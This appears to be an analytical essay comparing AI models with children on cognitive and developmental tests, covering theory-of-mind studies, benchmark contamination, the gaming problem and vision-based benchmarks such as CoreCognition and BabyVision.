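GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated well with the agreed ratings of five people, at 0.86 on average. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, provided the question is no more demanding on any other scale. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding hard questions to the test would lower the model's percentage correct but should leave its estimated ability about the same. Like the ability estimates from the Animal-AI arena, this estimate does not depend on which other models took the test.

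This also helps explain why tests with similar names give different results. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on a hard one.

The ratings can predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou and colleagues measured how well they do this with AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The method averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks.

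These results provide evidence about prediction, which is mostly missing when researchers give human tests to models. They do not establish that each scale measures what its name suggests. In two pairs, the scales correlated with each other above 0.8, which makes their effects hard to separate, and only about 300 questions contributed to the scores for understanding other minds. All the questions were text, so the scales cannot yet show whether a model can find a hidden object or follow a line across a page.

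Children could answer questions rated in the same way, which would give a nine-year-old and a model separate scores on each scale. But the scores would be comparable only if questions at a given level of demand were equally hard for children and models of equal ability. People who agree on how to rate a question may still be wrong about how hard it is for a machine.

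## Can a model pass because it has read about the test?

Even a test that measures the right ability can give a misleading score if the test taker already knows the answers. A person may have seen the questions before. A language model may also have read many similar questions and the research papers that explain the right answers, and its developer may have trained it to do well on that type of test.

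A false-belief story can illustrate these four kinds of exposure. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for it when he comes back?

| Kind of exposure | What the model met in training | Nearest equivalent for an animal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | This story and its answer | Taking the same test before |
| A close variant | The same plot with Sally, Anne and a marble | Taking a similar test before |
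| A description of the experiment | A textbook page explaining that people look where they left the object | None |
| Training aimed at the test | Many such stories, with rewards for right answers | Training by an experimenter |

An animal's experience of tests comes mostly from researchers, who can limit it and keep records. Herrmann and colleagues knew that their apes and toddlers had never taken their tests, and a researcher who trains a pigeon can report how many trials it had, though a pet dog may also have learned something useful from an owner who hides treats. Outsiders usually can't tell which of the four kinds of exposure a commercial model has had.

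Writing a new story rules out only the first kind. It does nothing about a textbook page that explains how all such stories end.

### The popcorn and the cat

The best-known dispute about exposure concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Half had plots like the one about the cat. In the other half, someone finds a closed container with the wrong label, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what that person will think is inside. A version of GPT-3 called davinci-002 solved 70 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

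Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed two of the stories in eight ways and tested the new versions on davinci-003 (GPT-3.5), a newer model that had solved 90 per cent of the original tasks. After each change, either the person in the story should no longer have the false belief, or the question was about someone who never had it.

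| Change to the story | Probability the model gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam, who finds the bag, cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and Sam believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
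| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The last change is the most revealing because it barely makes the story more difficult. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it is there. A model that had learned only that characters in these stories look in the wrong place would answer as GPT-3.5 did.

The results also depended on small details of the prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a second question, about which snack Sam was delighted to find. Ullman had first reported an error on that question too, but an extra space in the prompt had caused it.

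Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred sums like 5 × 5 but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table and not learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that eight examples based on two of the 40 tasks do not show how often a model fails. Failures found by looking for them are indeed poor evidence of a failure rate, but they are good evidence that an ability is unreliable. Kosinski also suggested that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency, but that can't explain the mistake about Mark.

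Kosinski's more useful response was to add control conditions. In the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each false-belief story had three matching versions in which the character's belief was true, for example because Sam looked inside the bag. Each of these four stories also had a reversed version, in which, for example, a bag labelled "popcorn" held chocolate. To solve one task, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly, half about the facts and half about the character's beliefs.

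GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 per cent to 60 when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20 when he also counted the controls. The older davinci-002 fell from 70 per cent to 5. GPT-4 solved 95 per cent of the original tasks and 75 per cent of the new ones, and the claim that it performs like a six-year-old comes from the 75 per cent score. By the same method, GPT-3.5 now scored below the average three-year-old, although Ullman describes the first version of the study as placing such models at the level of nine-year-olds.

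Neither age compares models and children on equal terms. The children's average comes from 178 earlier studies, and Kosinski notes that the models were scored more strictly than people usually are. Requiring 16 right answers per task also exaggerates differences between models. If the answers were independent, a model that got 90 per cent of them right would solve about 19 per cent of the tasks (0.90^16 ≈ 0.19), while one that got 98 per cent right would solve about 72 per cent.

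In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) think developers probably trained newer models specifically for these tasks, because performance jumped so suddenly. But the scoring could make a modest improvement look like a sudden jump, so the jump is weak evidence of special training.

The new items were a good defence against the simplest kind of exposure. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September. Recalling the ending of an old story would not help with the controls, because changing one sentence can reverse the answer. GPT-4 could still have learned the general pattern from descriptions of such experiments.

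Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task and suggested that a single ability may explain both. However, the 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would probably rank such different models in a similar order.

### Newer models and altered stories

Later models do much better on changes like Ullman's, though not on all of them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new stories, written on the same principles in case the models had read the originals. All four got most of the answers right, including those about a transparent container with a false label. Claude did worse when the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

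No model fully solved two of the variants about a moved object. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's summary of its reasoning describes this as a "classic false belief task" and includes the prediction that Adu will look on the chest. Claude seems to have followed a familiar pattern instead of the facts of the story. But the story, unlike Ullman's, does not say that Adu looks around the room, and a person might well walk to the chest first. With only one story for each variant, these failures are weak evidence about the models.

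Pang and colleagues predicted that a model trained specifically on false-belief tasks should attribute false beliefs where there are none. Testing this prediction can separate the explanations better. Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier research fit it. Versions of OpenAI's o1 got 96 to 100 per cent of the false-belief questions right, but only 36 to 49 per cent of the true-belief questions, so a test with only false-belief questions would have made them look nearly perfect. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5 per cent on false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent on true-belief questions.

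There may be another cause of o1's errors. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. A child watching puppets sees many details that don't matter, but when a written story mentions that someone left the room, readers may infer that this person has missed something important. The paper also cites an experiment in which people did worse on altered stories, although models did worse still. Researchers should therefore test people on the altered stories too, rather than assume they would get them all right.

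GPT-5 has done well on several newer tests. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a version of a 2007 experiment on whether knowing where an object is distorts people's predictions about someone who doesn't know. GPT-5 assigned almost 100 per cent probability to the place that fitted the character's belief, whether or not the model was told the true location. GPT-4o assigned that place 43 per cent when it was not told the location and about 77 per cent when it was. GPT-5 did clearly better, but the original experiment had been in print for years, so its training data may have included descriptions of it.

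Newly written tests reduce that worry. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. GPT-4 performed at adult level overall and beat adults on the questions with six levels. People seldom discuss beliefs six levels deep, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have succeeded by recalling answers. However, much of the task may be keeping track of a long sentence.

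### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Analogy problems let researchers change the materials without changing the rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, GPT models did much worse than people when a letter puzzle used an invented alphabet. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that Lewis and Mitchell also altered digit puzzles and story analogies, and that in most cases people again handled the changes better than the models did.

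Claire Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added children to the comparison. According to the University of Amsterdam, they gave letter puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine and four AI models. For example, if "ab" changes to "ac", what should "gh" change to? The test takers then had to apply the same kinds of rule to the Greek alphabet and to an alphabet of arbitrary symbols. The children solved an average of 67 per cent of the problems with symbols, while the models sometimes scored below 20 per cent.

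The symbol alphabet was probably as new to the children as it was to the models. But a model might fail only because it lost track of the order of the symbols. Researchers could check this by asking it which symbol comes next.

The university's announcement names only one of the four models, ChatGPT, and doesn't give its version, so the result can't be taken to describe the models of late 2026. The best evidence of progress on unfamiliar puzzles comes from a different test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which uses coloured grids. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 per cent of 100 new ARC puzzles when given the grids as numbers.

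### How to detect exposure and prevent it

The most direct check is to give a model the first half of a test item and see whether it produces the second half word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly read the item, but a model that fails this check may still remember the answer or know how such stories end. Researchers can also search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, write that contamination is virtually impossible to detect in closed models.

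They therefore tested 41 models with public weights, using 192 passages written for an earlier study. The best models got 74.5 per cent right, compared with about 83 per cent for people. The models were fairly small, with at most about 32 billion parameters, so the result is poor evidence about the leading ones. But because the models will not change, other researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same ones.

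A company can alter a closed model at any time. Hu and colleagues use "training away" to mean fixing the particular failures that critics report without changing how the model solves the problem. They compare it to a multiplication lookup table that gains an entry whenever someone finds one missing. The table's score improves on every published test, but the table still contains no method for multiplying. Ullman foresaw this and apologised in a footnote for probably making later researchers' work harder.

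Keeping the items secret prevents this for a while. François Chollet, who designed ARC, published 800 of its 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 for private testing, much as the Animal-AI competition hid its tasks. But the public puzzles let developers practise the format, and anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the secret puzzles to the company's computers. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from using shortcuts to solve the items.

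Another method is to have a program generate new items. One such program, ExploreToM, combines simple events, such as entering a room, moving an object or sending a message, and tracks what each character knows. When researchers used it to search for difficult stories, GPT-4o got only 9 per cent right, though this is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary stories. Ullman is concerned that developers can also use generators to train a model on so many examples that hardly any new story is new to it.

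Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made it harder to answer from memory by asking the model to produce a belief in a character instead of predicting what the character believes. The model did this by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, it might have to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen after someone has moved it. The researchers created 600 tasks by placing each of 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding.

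GPT-5 had a success rate of about 80 per cent and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, whom the researchers had screened with two easy tasks. But its results varied more than people's from one setting to another. If it had fully understood the task, changing the setting from a wedding to a military base should have made little difference.

Tests that require action introduce other reasons for failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times higher when it only had to answer questions about a finished story than when it had to act. It may have understood the beliefs but planned badly. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways. The games that Sohail and colleagues used also require action. But people have written a great deal about rock-paper-scissors, and models have biases about it, so the researchers replaced the three choices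 with the letters J, Q and Z.

### Could exposure create a false order?

Exposure to the tests is a particular problem for developmental scales because it may not affect all the steps equally. Psychologists, teachers and parents have written for decades about the hidden ball, the spread-out counters and Sally's marble. If a model has read more about the tasks for young children than about those for older ones, exposure will help it most on the lowest steps. Its scores could then fall as the steps get higher, even if its abilities had no such order.

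Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the items at each of four steps without having read about them. Of the items it could not otherwise solve, it remembers the answers to 90 per cent at the first step, 60 per cent at the second, 30 per cent at the third and none at the fourth. Its score at each step is

score = a + (1 − a)e

where a is the share it can solve unaided and e is the share of the others that it remembers. The scores would be 94, 76, 58 and 40 per cent. A researcher who saw only these numbers might conclude that the model had developed in the same order as a child.

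The size of this effect is uncertain. The internet also contains a vast number of school exercises and exam papers, which could help a model more on the higher steps than accounts of Piaget's experiments help it on the lower ones. Reading about a test should help less when the test uses pictures or movement. That may be one reason models that do well on written tests for young children do badly on picture puzzles for the same age.

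To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would need both famous and newly invented tasks for each step. If exposure created the order, that order should mostly disappear on the new tasks. Another approach, called concept hacking, changes a classic task so that its usual answer becomes wrong. Ullman changed only the false-belief stories, which tests one step and can't show whether the others depend on exposure to the same degree.

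### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a more general difficulty, which they call the gaming problem. They were mainly concerned with sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Researchers infer feelings in animals from markers, such as an animal tending a wound. A system trained on human text has learned from people's descriptions of their own feelings, so it can reproduce the markers that people find convincing, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Those markers are then not good evidence that the system has feelings, because it would produce them whether or not it felt anything.

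The same problem affects tests of reasoning, but less severely. A machine that describes pain may not feel any, but a sum it gets right is still correct if it learned arithmetic from a book. Children also learn multiplication from other people, and we still count them as able to multiply.

Kosinski makes this reply about theory of mind. He calls exposure to stories about people with differing beliefs "central to our argument", because a model might develop the ability from them. Children also seem to learn it partly this way. Those who take part in more family discussions tend to do better on theory-of-mind tests, and people with little exposure to language acquire the ability later.

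Ullman answers that a test can be valid for children and still be poor evidence about a machine. Children have far less text to learn from, and we have other reasons to think their minds work like ours. Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognised itself or that the test was useless for animals.

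The question is whether a model has learned something general or something closer to the robot's rule. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked for the answer inside two models with public weights, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They compared false-belief stories with two other tasks that involve an out-of-date record. In one, somebody photographs an object, which then moves. In the other, a computer program copies a list and then changes the original.

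Attention heads are small components that pass information between parts of the text, and the researchers measured how each one affected the answer. One group of heads responded when a record no longer matched the world, and a later group fetched the answer. Largely the same heads did this for beliefs, photographs and code. Adding the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories changed the model's answers about as strongly as adding the belief stories' own signal.

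A memorised story about Sally would not explain why the same heads keep track of a copied list. Success therefore depends partly on something general, at least in these models. But this general ability may not be the one psychologists credit to a child who passes. In people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, which suggests that people have some mechanism specifically for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models have anything similar. If they don't, passing a false-belief task would show that a model can keep track of out-of-date information, and it would need to pass other tests before anyone could say it understands people as a six-year-old does.

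## Do models master abilities in the order children do?

Moravec's paradox is an old reason to doubt that machines would master abilities in the order children do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. He argued that perception feels easy to people because their ancestors evolved it over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and hard.

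Moravec compared perception with reasoning, not the abilities of younger children with those of older ones. But vision-language models can take illustrated versions of children's tests, so researchers can now check directly whether models master abilities in the reverse of children's order.

### Twelve abilities, sorted by stage

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoreCognition, a test with 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. Core knowledge is the basic understanding of objects, space, number and other people that some psychologists believe humans are born with or develop very early. The test covers 12 abilities, with at least 95 questions on each. The researchers assigned five of them to Piaget's sensorimotor stage, four to the concrete operational stage and three to the formal operational stage. They left out the preoperational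 stage, which they regard as a transition without distinct new abilities.

The researchers tested 230 models, 25 of them commercial, with 11 different prompts. They asked each question several times with the options rotated, because some models favour a particular answer position, such as the first. The score was the share of right answers.

On average, the models did worse on the early abilities than on the late ones. The table gives the results for people and two of the models. Each ability has equal weight in the stage averages here.

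| Percentage correct | People | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensorimotor average** | 84 | 71 | 72 |
| Boundaries between objects | 86 | 87 | 81 |
| Continuity of objects | 79 | 63 | 61 |
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 74 |
| Spatial understanding | 76 | 68 | 65 |
| Perceptual constancy | 91 | 81 | 78 |
| **Concrete operational average** | 86 | 57 | 64 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 57 |
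| Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 74 |
| Conservation | 89 | 70 | 77 |
| Categories within categories | 72 | 58 | 50 |
| **Formal operational average** | 87 | 87 | 62 |
| Understanding what others want | 82 | 85 | 35 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 58 |
| Tool use | 92 | 97 | 92 |

If 75 per cent counts as a pass, GPT-4o passes all three formal operational abilities but fails all four concrete operational ones and three of the five sensorimotor ones, including object permanence. This contradicts any fixed order that puts object permanence before mechanical reasoning. The pass mark is crude, since people would also fail one concrete operational ability while passing the formal ones. But the mismatch does not depend on the pass mark, because GPT-4o scores 35 points below people on object permanence and above them on tool use.

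Models might still have a fixed order of their own, but finding it requires comparing several models. With the same pass mark, the paper's results for ten commercial models suggest this sequence: tool use, understanding what others want, boundaries, perceptual constancy, mechanical reasoning, conservation. Seven of the ten fit it exactly, and each of the other three would fit if one result changed. This is only a hint of a fixed order, because the sequence comes from the same results it is supposed to explain, and the ten models come from only five companies. If new models also fit the sequence, models would have an order that differs from the one in Piaget's theory.

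### Checking the table

InternVL3-78B seems to have the opposite profile to GPT-4o. Its averages fall from the first stage to the last, as a child's would. Like six other models in the paper's table of 30, it is much better at understanding what others see than what they want.

These seven models may not be real exceptions. They score 55 to 83 per cent on seeing what others see and 24 to 35 on understanding what others want. The other 23 models score 25 to 55 on the first and 52 to 88 on the second. Swapping the two columns for the seven would make their results look like the others'. The seven come from several developers, so a copying error seems more likely than a shared peculiarity in their training, although the table alone is not enough to confirm this. With the columns swapped, InternVL3-78B's stage averages would be 72, 55 and 75, close to GPT-4o's pattern, but its 74 per cent on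 object permanence would still be unusually high.

The paper also overstates how far models are behind people. The text says the three best models trail by 15.91, 21.57 and 22.53 points, which implies a human average of 90.82. The table gives a human average of 86.98, so the correct gaps are 12.07, 17.73 and 18.69 points. The gaps are still large, and the error does not affect the comparison between early and late abilities.

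A more serious problem is how the researchers assigned abilities to stages. No children took the test, so the expected order comes from Piaget's theory and the researchers' reading of it. They put tool use and understanding what others want in the formal operational stage, which usually begins at about 12. But infants can pull a string to get a reward before their first birthday, and many psychologists think that toddlers understand simple goals. GPT-4o did best on tool use and third best on understanding what others want. If both count as early abilities, its average on early abilities rises from 71 to 76 per cent, and the only late ability left is mechanical reasoning, at 78 per cent. This removes most of the difference between early and late abilities, although the low scores in the middle remain.

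Some questions may also be harder than their label suggests. In one type of object-permanence video, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. An infant who knows that the ball still exists could easily lose track of it. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, children aged two and a half found a reward only 57 per cent of the time after its container changed place. A model that fails the shuffling task may be poor at following moving cups, so its failure does not show that it lacks a one-year-old's knowledge that hidden objects still exist.

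### Do the late abilities depend on the early ones?

If late abilities build on early ones, models that are good at the early ones should tend to be good at the late ones too. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations between all 12 abilities across models and found that object permanence, continuity and spatial understanding were only weakly related to most later abilities. They conclude that models lack the "scaffolding" that supports children's development.

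Their other results complicate this conclusion, because most of the 12 abilities, including early ones, predicted how well models performed on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from another set of tests. The main exceptions were intuitive physics and seeing what others see. It is also unclear how strong the correlations would be in children, who did not take CoreCognition. Even tasks from the same Piagetian stage often correlate poorly in children.

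A more direct test would be to strengthen the early abilities. Li and colleagues suggest teaching models core knowledge before their main training. Developers could then check whether the later abilities were stronger or less fragile than in a model that skipped this step.

For each ability, the researchers also fitted a straight line to models' accuracy against their number of parameters. Seven of the nine sensorimotor and concrete operational abilities improved significantly less with size than the formal operational ones. Larger models were worse at working out what others see. The researchers think larger models may be more likely to answer from their own point of view, but they do not test this.

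Models trained to reason step by step also did no better than their ordinary counterparts on ten of the 12 abilities. But giving models a short description of the relevant concept raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent on average. The description may simply contain part of the answer, for example that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. Li and colleagues suggest instead that it helps the model retrieve knowledge it already has. If they are right, the model's score without the description underestimates its ability.

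### Reversing the answers

The researchers checked for shortcuts using a method called concept hacking. They altered the picture or video in 45 CoreCognition questions so that the same question had the opposite answer. For example, a straight bridge of constant width seems to narrow in the distance. A model might correctly say that the width is constant because it understands perspective, or because that is the usual answer to questions about bridges in photographs. A matching picture of a bridge that really narrows would distinguish between these explanations.

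| Original question | Altered question | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | Lack of core knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Lack of core knowledge |

A model that gets only the altered question right may be making the same mistake on both questions. If it answers as though bridges shrink with distance, it will get the ordinary bridge wrong but the altered one right, because that bridge does narrow.

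Most models did better than guessing on both the original and altered versions, but worse than people. People did about equally well on both, but almost no model did. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than guessing on the altered versions, which is strong evidence that they used a shortcut. Others had the opposite pattern.

The method works better for a model's whole set of answers than for any single pair. With two options per question, a model that guessed would get both versions right a quarter of the time and seem to have core knowledge. The 45 pairs cover 12 abilities, an average of fewer than four each, which is too few to show which abilities depend on shortcuts. Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger strengthens shortcuts or leaves the deficits in place, but they also report no straightforward relation between size and vulnerability to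 altered questions. Their evidence supports the more modest claim that size alone did not solve the problem in the models they tested.

### Puzzles for small children

*BabyVision*, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 per cent and adults 94.1, comes closer to testing pure perception. Its 22 kinds of puzzle include following a line through a tangle, finding an object's shadow and counting stacked blocks. Chen and colleagues found that the best model counted the blocks correctly 20.5 per cent of the time, while adults were always right. Several models scored zero on one of the line-following tasks, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3 per cent.

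The comparison with children rests on a much smaller test. The researchers gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children at one school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, during a 45-minute class. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The paper's summary describes the tasks as ones three-year-olds solve "effortlessly", which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Pro failing half of the full test but beating three-year-olds on the short version.

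*KidVis* has a weaker human sample, with just three children, who averaged 95 while GPT-5 scored 67. In the study, by Wang and colleagues, the children's averages for the six visual abilities ranged only from 93.8 to 96.4, so the results give no order of difficulty to compare with the models', and they cannot show at what age children acquire each ability. They do show that these children did much better than the models, and that the models had strengths and weaknesses the children did not share. GPT-5, for example, scored 82 for visual memory and only 48 for visual tracking.

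Some of the errors suggest that knowledge was overriding perception. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models often reported four. Larger models might know more about cats without seeing any better. In one family of models, the average score was 34 for the smallest, 39 for the middle one and 36 for the largest. The differences are too small to show that the largest model was worse than the middle one, but increasing size was clearly not closing a gap of more than 50 points.

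### How quickly the gap narrowed

Newer models do far better on *BabyVision*, at least with tools. Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot, released its K3 model in July 2026 and published *BabyVision* results for several leading models that could write and run Python programs (Kimi, 2026). Python lets a model enlarge part of a picture, separate its colours or measure distances. Kimi's earlier results for its K2.6 model include scores with and without Python.

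| Test taker | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% | – |

Claude Fable 5 came within four points of adults, about half a year after the paper reported a gap of 44 points. The claim that leading models see worse than a three-year-old is based on results for old models without tools.

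GPT-5.4 gained about 30 points from Python alone, so its reasoning must have been good enough to solve many puzzles that it failed when it relied on its own vision. But a program that traces a line pixel by pixel doesn't do what a child does when following the line by eye. The score with Python is relevant to someone who wants the puzzles solved, but a claim about the model's own visual development needs the score without Python, which Kimi's results for the newest models do not include.

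Later models may also have improved partly through practice, since Chen and colleagues published their puzzles and the models could have trained on them or on similar ones. Nobody has compared the newer models with children on the full test, and Claude Fable 5's score cannot be converted to an age because the children solved only 20 of the 388 puzzles.

### Children and models on the same tasks

*LEVANTE-bench* is a better test of whether models master abilities in the same order as children, because it measures how hard tasks are for children instead of taking this from a theory. Tan and colleagues compared about 309,000 answers from 1,547 children with answers from 19 models with public weights and three commercial ones. The questions covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, theory of mind, mental rotation and completing patterns.

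The first comparison was between whole tasks. Larger and more accurate models generally came closer to children's pattern of which of the six tasks were easy and which were hard. But six tasks allow only a rough comparison, and even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two halves of the group of children matched each other. The models were especially good at vocabulary and especially bad at mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. On that task, all the models did about as well as guessing.

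The order of difficulty was less similar for individual questions. Within a task, the correlation between a question's difficulty for children and for a model was usually positive but small. In mathematics, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. The hardest questions for models were about counting objects in a picture, which children learn long before fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. Models did better with solid shapes, but their rotation scores were so low that this may mean little.

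The researchers also compared wrong answers. Suppose half the children choose the right answer to a question, and 30, 10 and 10 per cent choose the three wrong ones. A model that chooses the right answer half the time but the wrong ones 10, 30 and 10 per cent of the time has the same accuracy. To measure the difference, Tan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ d ln(d/m)

where d is the share of children who choose an option, m is the share of the model's answers that choose it, and the sum covers all the options. D is 0 if the shares are identical. Here it is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.22.

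On mathematics, sentence comprehension and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were closest to those of the least able children, who were often the youngest. Larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. This is the best evidence so far that, on some tasks, weaker models resemble younger children in their answers as well as their total scores.

Guessing could explain part of the resemblance. Children and models that don't understand a question may both spread their answers evenly over the options. Comparing the small models with a program that guesses at random would show how much of the resemblance guessing doesn't explain. The small models' results also depended heavily on the prompt. In preliminary tests, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics ranged from 28 to 57 per cent, so a different wording might change which children it matches most closely.

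On vocabulary and pattern completion, the similarity between a model's mistakes and children's mistakes depended more on which model was tested than on the children's ability. The developmental pattern therefore held for three of the six tasks.

### A general factor is not a ladder

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a general factor of intelligence. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2024). A single factor accounted for much of the difference between models, and larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto also found that a few underlying dimensions capture most of the variation in models' benchmark scores (*Observational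 scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance*, 2024).

A general factor lets researchers rank models by overall ability with a single number, but it doesn't show which abilities come first, as a developmental scale would.

A general factor depends on how models differ from one another within each test and is unaffected by whether one test is harder than another. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 per cent on object permanence, which children develop early, and 50, 70 and 90 per cent on mechanical reasoning, which they develop later. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains them completely. If the scores for the two tests were swapped, every model would have scored higher on the early ability instead of the late one, but the correlation and the general factor would be the same.

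A general factor can therefore support a ranking of models. But calling one model "older" than another implies that their abilities develop in the order children's do, and the factor is not evidence of that. Even the ranking may work less well on tests that include pictures. Ilić and Gignac used tests for language models, whereas Li and colleagues found that performance on intuitive physics and on working out what others can see did not predict performance on most other benchmarks. Many public models are also adapted from the same few originals, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

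### Early abilities or visual ones?

The early abilities in these tests are mostly visual, while many of the late ones are easier to put into words. A child learns to follow a hidden ball by watching, but can learn a good deal about levers and tools from a book. When a model does better on tool use than on object permanence, it may be because the model masters abilities in a different order from children, or because tool use requires less vision.

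Most vision-language models combine a language model with a separate network that converts a picture into a form the language model can use, and much of the picture's detail can be lost in the conversion. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting a picture into small squares, as many such networks do, makes it hard to follow a line from one square to the next. Chen and colleagues blame the step from pictures to words. In one of their puzzles, lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in words and switched to the wrong line where two crossed.

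Models still failed most of the puzzles when they could answer by drawing, which suggests that describing the picture is not the whole problem. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on a subset of the puzzles. The best solved 18.3 per cent overall, and none solved a single maze. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the models that answered in words, because the systems were different.

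Results from written tests suggest that vision is a large part of the explanation. *CogLM* tested the same stages with written questions and gave GPT-4 an age of 20.

| Average score | Sensorimotor | Concrete operational | Formal operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written questions (*CogLM*) | 97% | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, pictures and videos (CoreCognition) | 71% | 57% | 87% |

With written questions, scores fall from the early stage to the late one, as Piaget's theory would predict, but with pictures the late stage has the highest score. The two tests use different models and questions and measure some different abilities, and only *CogLM* corrects its scores for guessing. GPT-4's training data may also have covered the classic tasks for small children more than the others. Still, a reversed order found only with pictures is poor evidence that machines in general master abilities in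 reverse.

The same explanation fits the mathematics results in *LEVANTE-bench*, where models had the most trouble counting objects in pictures and did relatively well on fractions. It also fits the improvement on *BabyVision* when models can examine pictures with Python. Tan and colleagues point out that networks built specifically for vision can do mental rotation very well, so the failures in their study reflect the limits of current vision-language models rather than of artificial vision in general.

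Poor vision does not fully explain these results. GPT-4o was slightly better than people at finding the boundaries between objects, a visual ability that children develop early. It did worst at working out what someone else can see, which requires spatial reasoning as well as seeing the scene clearly.

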